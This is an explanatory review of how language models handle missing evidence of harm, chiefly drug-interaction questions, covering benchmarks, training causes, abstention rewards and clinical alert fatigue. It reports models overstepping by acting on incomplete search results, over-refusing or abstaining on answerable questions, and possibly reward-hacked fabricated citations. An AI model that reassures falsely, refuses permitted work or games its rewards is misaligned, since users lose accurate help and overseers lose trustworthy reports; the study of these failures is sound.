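The same model can err in different directions on different tasks. Qwen reassured too readily about invented lists and hesitated too much over real drug labels. DeepSeek V4 Flash usually erred towards "unknown" in ClosureBench. But in a version with one complete source and one partial source, it treated a fact missing from the partial source as false 30% of the time and rarely made the opposite mistake.

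### What newer models do

None of the three benchmarks includes the strongest models of late 2026. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on those models. It tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra as agents that can take actions for a user. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Two reservations match the name, but the search tool may show only one. An agent that cancels the one it sees without asking has assumed there is no other. The table shows how often the agents acted when two records matched, as an average for 36 earlier agents and a range for the three newest.

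| What the search shows | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One match, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One match, and the tool's description says it returns only the first | 84% | 38–81% |
| One match, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The first row is not really a failure of the agents, because the tool's description gave them no reason to doubt that the list was complete. In the next two rows, the newest models almost always stopped when a limitation was stated beside the result, but did so much less often when the same limitation was stated only in the tool's description. This suggests that a drug database should include a warning about gaps with each blank result, because a model may not apply a warning that it read elsewhere.

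*From Evidence to Action* (2026) similarly found that agents using DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models still went ahead in 20 to 23 of 43 cases where a required record was missing. Presenting the relevant search results together reduced this to between 13 and 18 cases, although the drop was statistically clear only for Qwen.

Other tests show recent models hesitating too much. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave agents decades of satellite images and asked about changes on the ground. Twelve of the questions had too few clear images to support an answer, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra correctly abstained in all 36 attempts at these. But on 41 answerable questions that required mapping something such as forest loss, they abstained in 46% to 67% of attempts, mostly without looking at any images. When they answered such questions, they were right at least 85% of the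 time.

A model can be cautious about thin evidence without hesitating as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of the 36 attempts where it lacked enough evidence, but in only 4% of attempts across all the questions about what was on the ground. GPT-6 Sol did about as well, so GPT-6.1 Sol's greater hesitation is not simply a result of models improving.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, once with the right answer among the options and once without it. With the right answer included, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63% across the models. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The models differed far more in how willing they were to answer in general than in how they reacted to the change. The researchers count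 every abstention as false when the right answer is available. This seems harsh, since the models had no access to the studies and may not have known an obscure finding.

Models also respond differently to the same evidence about a patient. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B parts of 50 invented cases, and let them diagnose, ask for another fact or hand the case to a doctor. In 137 of 200 situations, at least two of the models chose differently. When given all the facts in the case file, Gemini made a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen still asked for more in half of the cases. Qwen hadn't been told that there were no more facts to request, so some of those requests may have been reasonable.

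A better test of frontier models would give each of them the same facts in four versions, with the source either complete or partial and the text either stating this or only implying it. If models reassured too readily only when the text implied that the source was partial, that would mean they misjudge sources. If they still hesitated when the text stated that the source was complete, that would mean they don't apply what they have read. The questions would be about real safety records and worded as ordinary users would ask them, without offering a choice between two labels.

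The researchers would also need to record what each model looked up. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a method for scoring answers to questions about whether something happened. By default, 70% of the score depends on how the agent searched and 30% on its answer. An agent that says "no" without checking the expected places loses most of the credit, even if it is right. The satellite test suggests applying the same standard to "unknown", because a model that hasn't opened the images can't tell whether the evidence is missing.

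## Does the error come from training text or from rewards?

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and it could learn to treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety at any of them. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which produces a *base model*. The model then learns to imitate example answers in *supervised fine-tuning*. Finally, developers apply a *reward signal*, a score that makes some answers more likely and others less. The score can come from a prediction of which answers people will prefer, or from a program that checks each answer against a key.

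False reassurance has three plausible causes. Models may copy it from text and labels that treat missing information as a "no". They may learn from rewards that answering "unknown" never earns a reward. Or they may reason poorly about facts they don't have, however they were trained. Each cause has some evidence behind it, but very little of that evidence comes from questions about blank records.

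### Silence in text and labels

Reference works write "no known interaction" both for drug pairs that showed no interaction when studied and for pairs that were never studied, so a model trained to predict this text learns to use the same phrase for both. If leaflets and websites then tell readers that these combinations are fine, the model also learns to infer safety from "no known interaction".

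Training text also lacks the results that nobody published. In 2010, a team from IQWiG, Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments, reported on unpublished trials of the antidepressant reboxetine. Data on 74% of the patients had not been published, and the published trials alone made the drug look more effective and less harmful than it was. A model trained on every published paper about a drug can still lack most of the evidence.

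The tone of the training text may matter too. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counts expressions of certainty and doubt in training text and in four collections of example answers of the kind used for fine-tuning. In the training text, their frequency varies by subject. These counts show what models could have imitated, but not whether imitation causes the error.

The labeled data that developers use to train and test software has the clearest examples of missing evidence being treated as a firm "no". In Blotske and colleagues' two-drug task, the "non-interacting" pairs came from category A of the Lexi-Drugs reference, which means "no known interaction". The pharmacists who reviewed the pairs may have caught some mistakes, but they couldn't rule out an interaction that nobody had studied.

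Blotske and colleagues criticize DDI-Corpus, an older collection that developers have used to train and test several language models. It lists warfarin and Coumadin as having no relation, although Coumadin is a brand name for warfarin. The labels in DDI-Corpus describe sentences, so "no relation" means only that a particular sentence mentions both names without describing an interaction. Anyone who reads the label as a fact about the drugs mistakes the lack of a described interaction in one sentence for evidence that the drugs don't interact in patients.

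Developers of software that predicts interactions have a similar problem. Databases list pairs that interact but seldom pairs that don't, so developers commonly take their negative examples from the unlisted pairs. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, 100 of them dangerous, if a database listed half of the dangerous pairs, about 5% of the negative labels would be wrong. The same mistake affects testing. If the software correctly predicts an unlisted interaction, the test counts it as a false alarm.

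MedCalc-Bench, a standard test of whether models can calculate clinical risk scores, counts any finding that a patient's note doesn't mention as absent or normal. Vera Zúñiga checked 584 of the benchmark's training case reports. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the patient's risk category, and for HEART, a score for chest pain, only 13% did. The answer key still gives a definite score for the rest, so a model that asks for the missing facts loses marks.

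Chest X-ray data have the same weakness. CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 images that Stanford researchers released in 2019, takes its labels from radiologists' reports. A program marks each finding as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. If it marks no disease as present or uncertain, it labels the image "No Finding". Many developers also convert "not mentioned" into "absent" before training. This is usually right for a collapsed lung, which a radiologist is unlikely to leave out, but much less reliable for an old rib fracture in a patient whose doctor asked about pneumonia.

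All of this fits the idea that the error comes from training text and labels, but it isn't direct evidence. Nobody appears to have shown that training a language model on such labels makes its safety answers more reassuring. Some of the data serve only as tests, so models may never have learned from them.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining produces errors even when every sentence in the text is true, but this doesn't settle the question either. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem reaches this bound by subtracting 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the subtraction is only about half a percentage point. The question of whether two drugs interact has only one wrong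 answer, so the theorem subtracts 2, which puts the bound below zero and means the theorem doesn't guarantee any errors.

### What grading does to "unknown"

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors survive later training because of how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess might earn the point, so guessing is the best policy however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may score it below an answer that contains invented facts. Rewards in training often follow the same rule. According to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the standard reward for short factual questions is one for a right answer and zero for an error or an expression of uncertainty.

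Take the earlier pair of drugs, which had a 90% chance of being safe together before anyone looked and a 90.5% chance after a blank record. Under ordinary grading, "safe" earns 0.905 points on average and "unknown" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the penalty is

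*t*/(1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 95%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.95/0.05, or 19 points. Answering "safe" then earns 0.905 − 0.095 × 19 = −0.90 points on average, so "unknown" becomes the better answer.

| Answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (50% threshold) | Penalty of 9 (90% threshold) | Penalty of 19 (95% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
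| "Harmful" | 0.095 | −0.81 | −8.05 | −17.10 |

With a 90% threshold, "safe" still comes out slightly ahead, so the right penalty depends on how bad the harm would be.

The calculation assumes that the grader knows whether each pair is safe. Nobody knows this for unstudied pairs, so a test designer may use a database instead, as RxSafeBench did. A blank record then makes "safe" the correct answer by definition. That answer earns a full point and avoids the penalty, however large it is, so a well-designed reward can fail because of faulty labels.

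Kalai and colleagues prove which answer scores best under ordinary grading, but not that models learned to guess for this reason. Their argument applies to guesses of "harmful" as well as "safe". If two drugs share an enzyme and have an 80% chance of interacting, the best guess is "harmful", even if no interaction has been recorded. Ordinary grading would therefore produce false reassurance mainly because most pairs are harmless. A model that had merely copied the step from "no known interaction" to "safe" would also call the enzyme-sharing pair safe.

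### Raters who dislike hedging

Many questions have no answer key, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers. They train a *reward model* to predict people's choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03. Statements with emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain", averaged 0.82, and those with hedges, such as "I think", averaged −1.86. Human raters were also biased against hedges, and they slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. False reassurance is usually phrased the way these raters preferred, as a plain statement such as "You can take these together".

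*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models score the same answer higher when it comes with a higher confidence rating, even if people had rejected that answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar bias in newer reward models. All of them scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge. A correction described in the paper reduced the bias in every model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarizes studies that trace the penalty for hedging to human raters, who are also less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text.

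This is direct evidence that reward models penalize hedges. It is less clear whether they penalize "Nobody has studied this combination", which is a plain statement about the research record. None of the four papers appears to have tested sentences like that.

Training for a friendly tone may add to the problem. In 2025, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher at the University of Oxford trained five models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks that included medical advice, and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Such a model might also wrongly reassure an anxious patient who asks whether two pills are safe together, although the study didn't test blank records. The researchers had the models imitate warm answers and used no rewards, so this effect came from imitation.

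### The same model after each stage

Testing a single model after each stage of training can show which stage causes the error. The developers of Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released a copy from every stage, and two teams have tested the 8-billion-parameter copies.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted confident errors on 22,267 factual questions, meaning wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 95% per word or word fragment. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. In one, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The table combines both sets of results.

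| Tülu 3 after | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Average abstention when it was right to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 | 4% | 44% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 43% |
| Training on people's preferences | 621 | 12% | 53% |
| Rewards for answers that pass a check | 852 | 13% | 51% |

On factual questions, the model gave more confident answers after each training stage, and a growing share of them were wrong. The increase began with imitation training, before the developers had used any reward. The exact counts may be unreliable, because the tables in *The Alignment Paradox* imply three different numbers of confident errors (23, 38 and 63) for the same base model.

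On unanswerable questions, preference training raised abstention by 10 percentage points, so it can't simply have taught the model that answering "unknown" is never rewarded. The last stage, which rewards only answers that pass a check, lowered abstention by 2 points, and by 1 point in the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3.

One exception to the averages matters for safety questions. When a question left out a necessary fact, as with the dog's weight, abstention got worse after pretraining, with a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example answers included few questions of this kind. If so, the error comes from the training data, not the rewards. Abstention also varied widely among finished models from several companies, from almost perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

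If an error becomes more common after a stage of training, that alone doesn't show what in the stage caused it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models before and after later training, which raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. A simple evaluator based only on surface features preferred the trained models' output 86% of the time, mostly because it contained more citations. This is what we would expect if rewards caused the increase, but the models may also just have become better at following instructions, including the instruction to cite sources. Naboulsi's verdict on whether rewards are the cause is "possibly, but not proven". Proving it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

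### Training models to reason

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two models trained to reason step by step and compared each with the model it was built from. Average abstention fell from 71% to 43% for s1.1 and from 66% to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill, although both answered more of the ordinary questions correctly. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where such models do best. Letting s1.1 reason longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of problems and got worse on another.

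The researchers suspect that rewards for definite answers are responsible. The evidence is indirect, because both models learned to reason by imitating reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, not directly from rewards. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, had itself learned partly through rewards. Tülu 3's developers did use rewards directly, and the drop for that model was only a point or two.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in seven reasoning models, which reasoned for at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones when they should have stopped early and abstained. Further training that rewarded efficient reasoning made them better at abstaining. A reward can therefore reduce the problem even if imitation helped to cause it.

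### Rewards that give credit for "I don't know"

Several other teams have changed the reward and measured the effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a reward that uses almost the same scoring as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. The model gets one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and it loses λ points for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). A deduction of 19 gives the 95% threshold from the earlier example. The paper suggests a deduction of 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives a threshold of 99%.

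*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a reward of one point for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and zero for an error. Before this training, Qwen3-8B rarely abstained. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of often obscure facts, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from roughly three quarters of all questions to about 27%. The model still attempted almost half of the questions, even though abstaining on all of them would have earned the full reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

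Huang and colleagues instead limited how far preference training could widen the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. In Mistral-7B, this cut confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary preference training.

Training can also make a model abstain more without making it much better at choosing when. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes a 3-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned to abstain. Correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Before fine-tuning, it had answered 49.1% of the answerable questions correctly, and 43.2% of those it later skipped, so whether it knew the answer had little effect on which questions it skipped. On safety questions, a model like this would give false reassurance less often, but it would also answer "unknown" about many combinations that researchers have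 tested.

The experiments are direct evidence that training objectives can make a model more or less likely to answer "I don't know". They don't prove that ordinary rewards caused the original problem, since a new reward could also correct a fault that came from the training text. The questions were also mostly about facts that somebody knows, so a model trained on them may learn to recognize gaps in its own memory without learning to recognize gaps in the medical literature.

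### Failing to consider the missing fact

Watanabe and colleagues blame poor reasoning, because most of the errors they classified came from filling in plausible values for missing items. They think models don't consider everything the missing fact could be, including the unlikely possibilities, and that changing how readily models abstain won't fix that.

GPT-5.5 made fewer errors when it reasoned at length, which supports this view, but AbstentionBench's results seem to contradict it. The form of the question may explain the difference. GPT-5.5 had to identify which of two cases was decidable, which prompted it to check what was missing, while the models in AbstentionBench only had to answer.

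Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the reasoning models expressed more doubt in their reasoning than in their final answers, which were still definite. In such cases, a model may have detected that information was missing and answered anyway. A reward for definite answers would explain that better than a failure to consider the possibilities. But some of the doubt may only be stylistic, because s1.1 learned to interrupt itself with "Wait" and to criticize its own work.

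Poor reasoning could also result from training. If a model has rarely been trained on problems where a missing fact changes the answer, it may not have learned to check for missing facts. Better examples might then improve its reasoning, in which case the training data and poor reasoning would both explain the error.

### The experiment that would decide

The best way to separate these causes would be to test one model before and after each training stage on matched questions, which keep the facts the same and change only how complete the source is. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The two studies of Tülu 3 compared stages but did not use matched questions. Min et al. and Belardinelli et al. wrote matched questions but tested only finished models.

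| Main cause | When unjustified "no" answers would become common | What should reduce them most |
|---|---|---|
| Text in pretraining | Already in the base model | Text that separates studied from unstudied cases |
| Example answers | During supervised fine-tuning | Examples that answer "unknown" when the source is partial |
| Rewards | During training with rewards | Credit for "unknown" when the source is partial |
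| Poor reasoning | At no particular stage | Asking the model to list what the missing fact could be |

Each question must be tested with both partial and complete sources. A training stage that only made the model more likely to answer "no" would look harmful if tested on partial sources alone and helpful if tested on complete sources alone.

The wording of the prompt would also have to stay the same. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model and 1,630 as a finished chatbot with its usual chat format. Without that format, the chatbot made 864. Almost half of the increase came from the format, not from what the model had learned.

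To isolate the effect of rewards, researchers would then train several copies of the model from the same stage, on the same questions. They would give one copy no reward for answering "unknown" and reward another for it whenever the source was incomplete. They would train a third on an answer key that marks every blank record as safe, to measure the damage done by such labels. The copies of Tülu 3 and the questions in ClosureBench are already public, but researchers would also need questions that only imply whether a record is complete, as most real drug databases do.

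## What should an answer say when no harm is documented?

Developers have to decide how a model should answer when it has found no report of harm. It can warn the user by default, reassure them only as far as the evidence allows, or search further and ask questions before answering. Each policy has supporters, and AI companies' published guidance mixes all three.

### The case for each policy

The main argument for warning by default is that a missed danger usually does far more harm than an unnecessary warning. *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) adds that people often don't know there is a danger to ask about. The researchers showed models pictures and written logs of everyday life and tested whether the models would warn about risks such as eating wild mushrooms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the best models then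 but is now dated, recognized 71% of the risks in pictures and 64% of those in text. Every scenario contained a risk that the researchers had confirmed, so the test couldn't measure how often a model warns when there is no risk.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, includes a mild form of this policy (OpenAI, 2025). Under the Model Spec, answers on medical, legal and financial matters should include a concise disclaimer. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. A good answer explains the likely cause and when to see a doctor, while a bad one just gives a diagnosis.

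Anthropic's guidance leans towards giving as much reassurance as the evidence supports. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and lists unnecessary caveats and overcautious medical answers among the faults Claude should avoid. It also warns that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person asking.

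The same document calls for calibration, which means expressing neither more nor less confidence than the model has. It also forbids creating a false impression with technically true statements. "No interactions have been reported" can create one if the model has information that nobody has studied the drugs and the patient is likely to think the drugs are safe together.

The argument for searching or asking first is that it may produce better evidence within seconds, while the other two policies use only the evidence at hand. OpenAI told its models to fill gaps from context or trusted sources, and to question the user only if still uncertain. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, the model should ask for the name on the label. Guessing that the pill is ibuprofen and refusing to answer both count as violations. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released healthcare versions of its models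 that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A model that searches still needs a policy for what to say when it finds nothing.

OpenAI has revised its guidance since 2025, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The October version, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organized around five values, including minimizing harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Models don't always follow such guidance. When OpenAI measured compliance with the Model Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

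The 2025 version also ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. But the ranking doesn't show how much better each answer is than the next, so we can't use it to decide whether "probably safe" is better than no answer for a pair of drugs that is 90.5% likely to be safe.

### When another check is worth its cost

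A simple rule from decision theory does include amounts. Let *p* be the probability that the combination is harmful, *H* the cost of the harm and *C* the cost of one more check. Going ahead without checking has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. If the check would always reveal the harm in time, checking costs only *C*. It is therefore worth checking when *pH* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*H*

If preventing one harm is worth 50 checks, another check is worthwhile when the risk of harm is above 2%. Among the earlier drug pairs with blank records, those with a 9.5% risk need another check and those with a 1.1% risk don't. Checking all 910 of the lower-risk pairs would prevent 10 harms, which is worth only 500 checks. Checking all 995 of the higher-risk pairs would prevent 95 harms, which is worth 4,750 checks.

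Passing means only that another check isn't worth doing. If the possible harm were death instead of a bad night, *H* might be 5,000. The threshold would fall to 0.02%, and both pairs would need a check.

The cost of checking matters just as much. The costs below are invented, and the harm is still 50.

| Next step | Cost | Threshold | Worth it at 1.1%? | Worth it at 9.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model looks up how the body clears each drug | 0.01 | 0.02% | Yes | Yes |
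| The model asks the user one question | 0.1 | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| The user phones a pharmacist | 1 | 2% | No | Yes |
| The user waits a week to see a specialist | 10 | 20% | No | No |

A model that can search should nearly always do so before it answers a safety question, because searching takes almost none of the user's time or effort. Referring the user to someone else takes more of both, so the model should do that only when the remaining risk justifies it.

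Real checks miss some harms. If a check reveals only a share *s* of them, the threshold rises to *C*/(*sH*), so a check with *C* = 1 that catches half of the harms is worth doing only when the risk is above 4%. Searching a copy of the same database again reveals nothing new, so its *s* is zero and it is never worth doing. Checks can also raise false alarms, and a patient who gives up a useful medicine because of one is harmed too.

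The hardest number to supply is still *p*. If one pharmacist puts it at 1% and another at 10%, and the detection probability is only 5%, they will still be on opposite sides of the 2% threshold after a blank record. The rule can't resolve their disagreement, but it shows that they disagree about how the drugs work, not about how cautious to be.

### What unnecessary warnings cost

When the detection probability is 90%, a model that warned about every pair with a blank record would give 90 unnecessary warnings for each useful one. Each warning takes little time to read, but people who see so many unnecessary ones learn to stop reading them.

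Hospitals have seen this with software that warns doctors about the drugs they prescribe. Doctors override many of these warnings and prescribe the drug anyway. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, cites an older study in which override rates for interaction alerts ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make overriding a habit, so doctors also miss the alerts that could prevent harm, a problem called *alert fatigue*.

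A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are making mistakes. The review also describes a hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which staff later judged clinically insignificant. A doctor there who overrode nine alerts in ten might have been right every time. But about four of the 48 did matter, and a doctor who has stopped reading alerts will override those too. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted the new version more readily.

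An alert can also be correct but not useful. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, most alerts had appropriate content, but many weren't relevant to the patient. Similarly, a chatbot's standard advice to consult a doctor is almost never wrong but can be unhelpful. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, a systematic review from September 2026, concludes from one hospital study that choosing the right alert threshold matters as much as the accuracy of the database behind the alert.

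Doctors respond to stronger and more specific warnings. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, from 2026, covers about 124,000 prescription alerts of all kinds at a specialist hospital.

| Level of alert | Number of alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 97% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1% |

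The levels covered different problems, and reminders were used for the least risky problems, so wording and prominence can't explain the whole difference. Even so, 42% of the alerts did almost nothing but take up doctors' attention.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines software that warned doctors only about patients whose genes make them slow to clear certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of these alerts, far below the median for interaction alerts. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and, by the study's counts, only about 4% of the others. Perhaps the doctors inferred from the absence of reported harm that patients who had already taken the drugs could take them again.

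A model can also be so cautious that it refuses a harmless request, which researchers call *over-refusal*. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues gave Llama 2 a set of 250 safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. It refused 38% outright. Llama 2 is long out of date, but recent models still decline questions they could answer, as GPT-6 Astra did in the satellite test. Declining doesn't protect someone holding two pill bottles, who will have to guess or ask elsewhere.

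### Asking only what could change the decision

Too many questions can be as tiresome as too many warnings. In September 2026, Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, published a way to limit the number of questions. He tested it on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six clinical calculators, including the HEART score for chest pain.

A language model reads the doctor's note and labels each fact present, absent or unknown. It must support each claim with an exact quotation. If the quotation isn't in the note, ordinary code changes the label to "unknown". If the only labels were "yes" and "no", a fact that the note doesn't mention would usually be labeled "no".

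The code works out the lowest and highest scores still possible, as in the stroke example earlier, and uses these bounds to choose its questions. A HEART score of 0 to 3 means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk. Suppose the facts in the note add up to 2 points, and the only missing fact is a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, which can add up to 2 more. The final score could be from 2 to 4, so the risk could be low or moderate, and the system asks for the test result. If the known facts add up to 0, the system doesn't ask, because the score can't exceed 2 and the risk is low whatever the result.

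The table shows the results when Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes and a simulated doctor answered every question correctly, except that some troponin results weren't ready yet. In the third row, Claude Opus 5.5 handled the whole task and chose its own questions.

| Policy | Right category | Questions per case | Placed in too low a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every missing fact | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
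| Ask only if the answer could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
| Let Claude Opus 5.5 decide what to ask | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| Treat missing facts as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |

When the system asked only the questions that mattered, it asked half as many with no loss of accuracy. The third label, "unknown", also made reading errors less dangerous. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that runs on a laptop, overlooked 17% of the findings that a note explicitly ruled out. It labeled them "unknown", so the system asked about them instead of assuming an answer.

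In a harder test, the simulated doctor couldn't answer a tenth of the questions and got some others wrong. Treating missing facts as normal then had the highest accuracy of the four policies, at 88.0%, compared with 87.0% for selective questioning and 83.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the accuracy figure counts every "can't tell" as an error, which favors systems that ask few questions because they seldom have to give that answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the most dangerous system, since treating missing facts as normal placed 8.4% of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.3% for selective questioning.

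Vera Zúñiga assigned the highest category still possible when the deciding fact was unavailable. In effect, the system asks for the fact first and warns by default only if asking fails. This default put 10% to 13% of patients in too high a category when the doctor was unreliable.

The 8.5% doesn't estimate the rate in real emergency departments, because half of the cases were chosen so that the note didn't determine the category. The notes were also cleaner than real ones. More importantly for drug questions, a doctor can usually supply the missing inputs to a clinical score, whereas a patient can tell a model about doses, kidney disease and other medicines but not whether an unstudied pair of drugs interacts.

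### Do models look before they act?

A policy of checking first works only if models follow it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested this in September with four models. Each model had to decide whether to launch a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity, and could look at safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and calling off the launch earned nothing.

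The 900 scenarios varied the probability of a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), how serious it would be, how the evidence was presented and what looking at it required. When the models were offered the evidence directly, Claude Opus 4.8 looked at it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3, the oldest of the four, 48%.

The severity of the possible problem made the largest difference. o3 looked 15% of the time when severity was negligible and 89% when it was high. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always looked when they didn't have to give up any points to do so. When looking meant giving up 60 points, Claude Opus 4.8 looked 72% of the time and the others between 18% and 33%.

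The stated probability mattered much less. When it rose from 10% to 70%, the three models that had room to increase looked at the evidence only 13 to 21 percentage points more often. The decision rule implies a stronger response. If a problem would certainly cause a failure and looking would certainly reveal it, looking is worthwhile when the probability is above the number of points deducted for looking divided by 150. For a 60-point deduction, that threshold is 40%, so a model should look when the probability is 70% but not when it is 10%.

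Tafveez then changed one feature at a time in cases where a model had skipped the evidence. Making the evidence free changed the decision in at least 91% of cases for every model. Raising the probability to 70% changed it in 9% of cases for o3, 19% for GPT-5.5, 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66% for Claude Opus 4.8. More than 90% of Sonnet's explanations mentioned the higher probability, even though the model usually made the same choice as before. Some of the unchanged choices were probably right, since a negligible flaw isn't worth 60 points however likely it is.

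This weakness could matter when no harm is recorded. The two drug pairs with risks of 1.1% and 9.5% may differ only in probability, with the same possible harm and the same cost of checking. A model that responds mainly to severity and cost would tend to check both pairs or neither. The test may also overstate the models' ability, because they were told that evidence was available and what checking would cost. A patient's question doesn't include that information.

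### An answer to a drug question

Suppose a woman who takes a blood pressure medicine asks whether she can add an allergy pill that has been on sale for eight months. Both drugs are invented. The databases list no interaction between them, and nobody has tested them together in people. A good answer might read:

> I recommend checking with a pharmacist before you take the first allergy pill, and continuing your blood pressure medicine as usual. I looked at both labels and an interaction database today and found no reported problem with this pair. That is only limited reassurance, because the allergy pill is new, I found no study of the two together, and even a fairly common problem might not have reached the database yet. There is also some concern because, in laboratory tests, the allergy pill blocks an enzyme that clears about half of your blood pressure medicine. If that happens in your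 body too, the level of the medicine could double and your blood pressure could drop too far. The pharmacist may be able to suggest a different allergy pill. Have you already taken both, and do you take anything else? If you feel faint, it's safest to lie down and call a doctor, or an ambulance if you pass out.

The answer starts with what to do, for readers who stop after one sentence. It then covers what the model searched, what that search could have missed, and what the drugs' mechanism suggests. It gives no percentage, in line with OpenAI's 2025 advice to express uncertainty in ordinary words unless the user asks for numbers. The closing question is worth asking because either reply could change the advice.

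If the allergy pill had been in use for 30 years, the database might show exactly the same blank result, but the answer should be much shorter:

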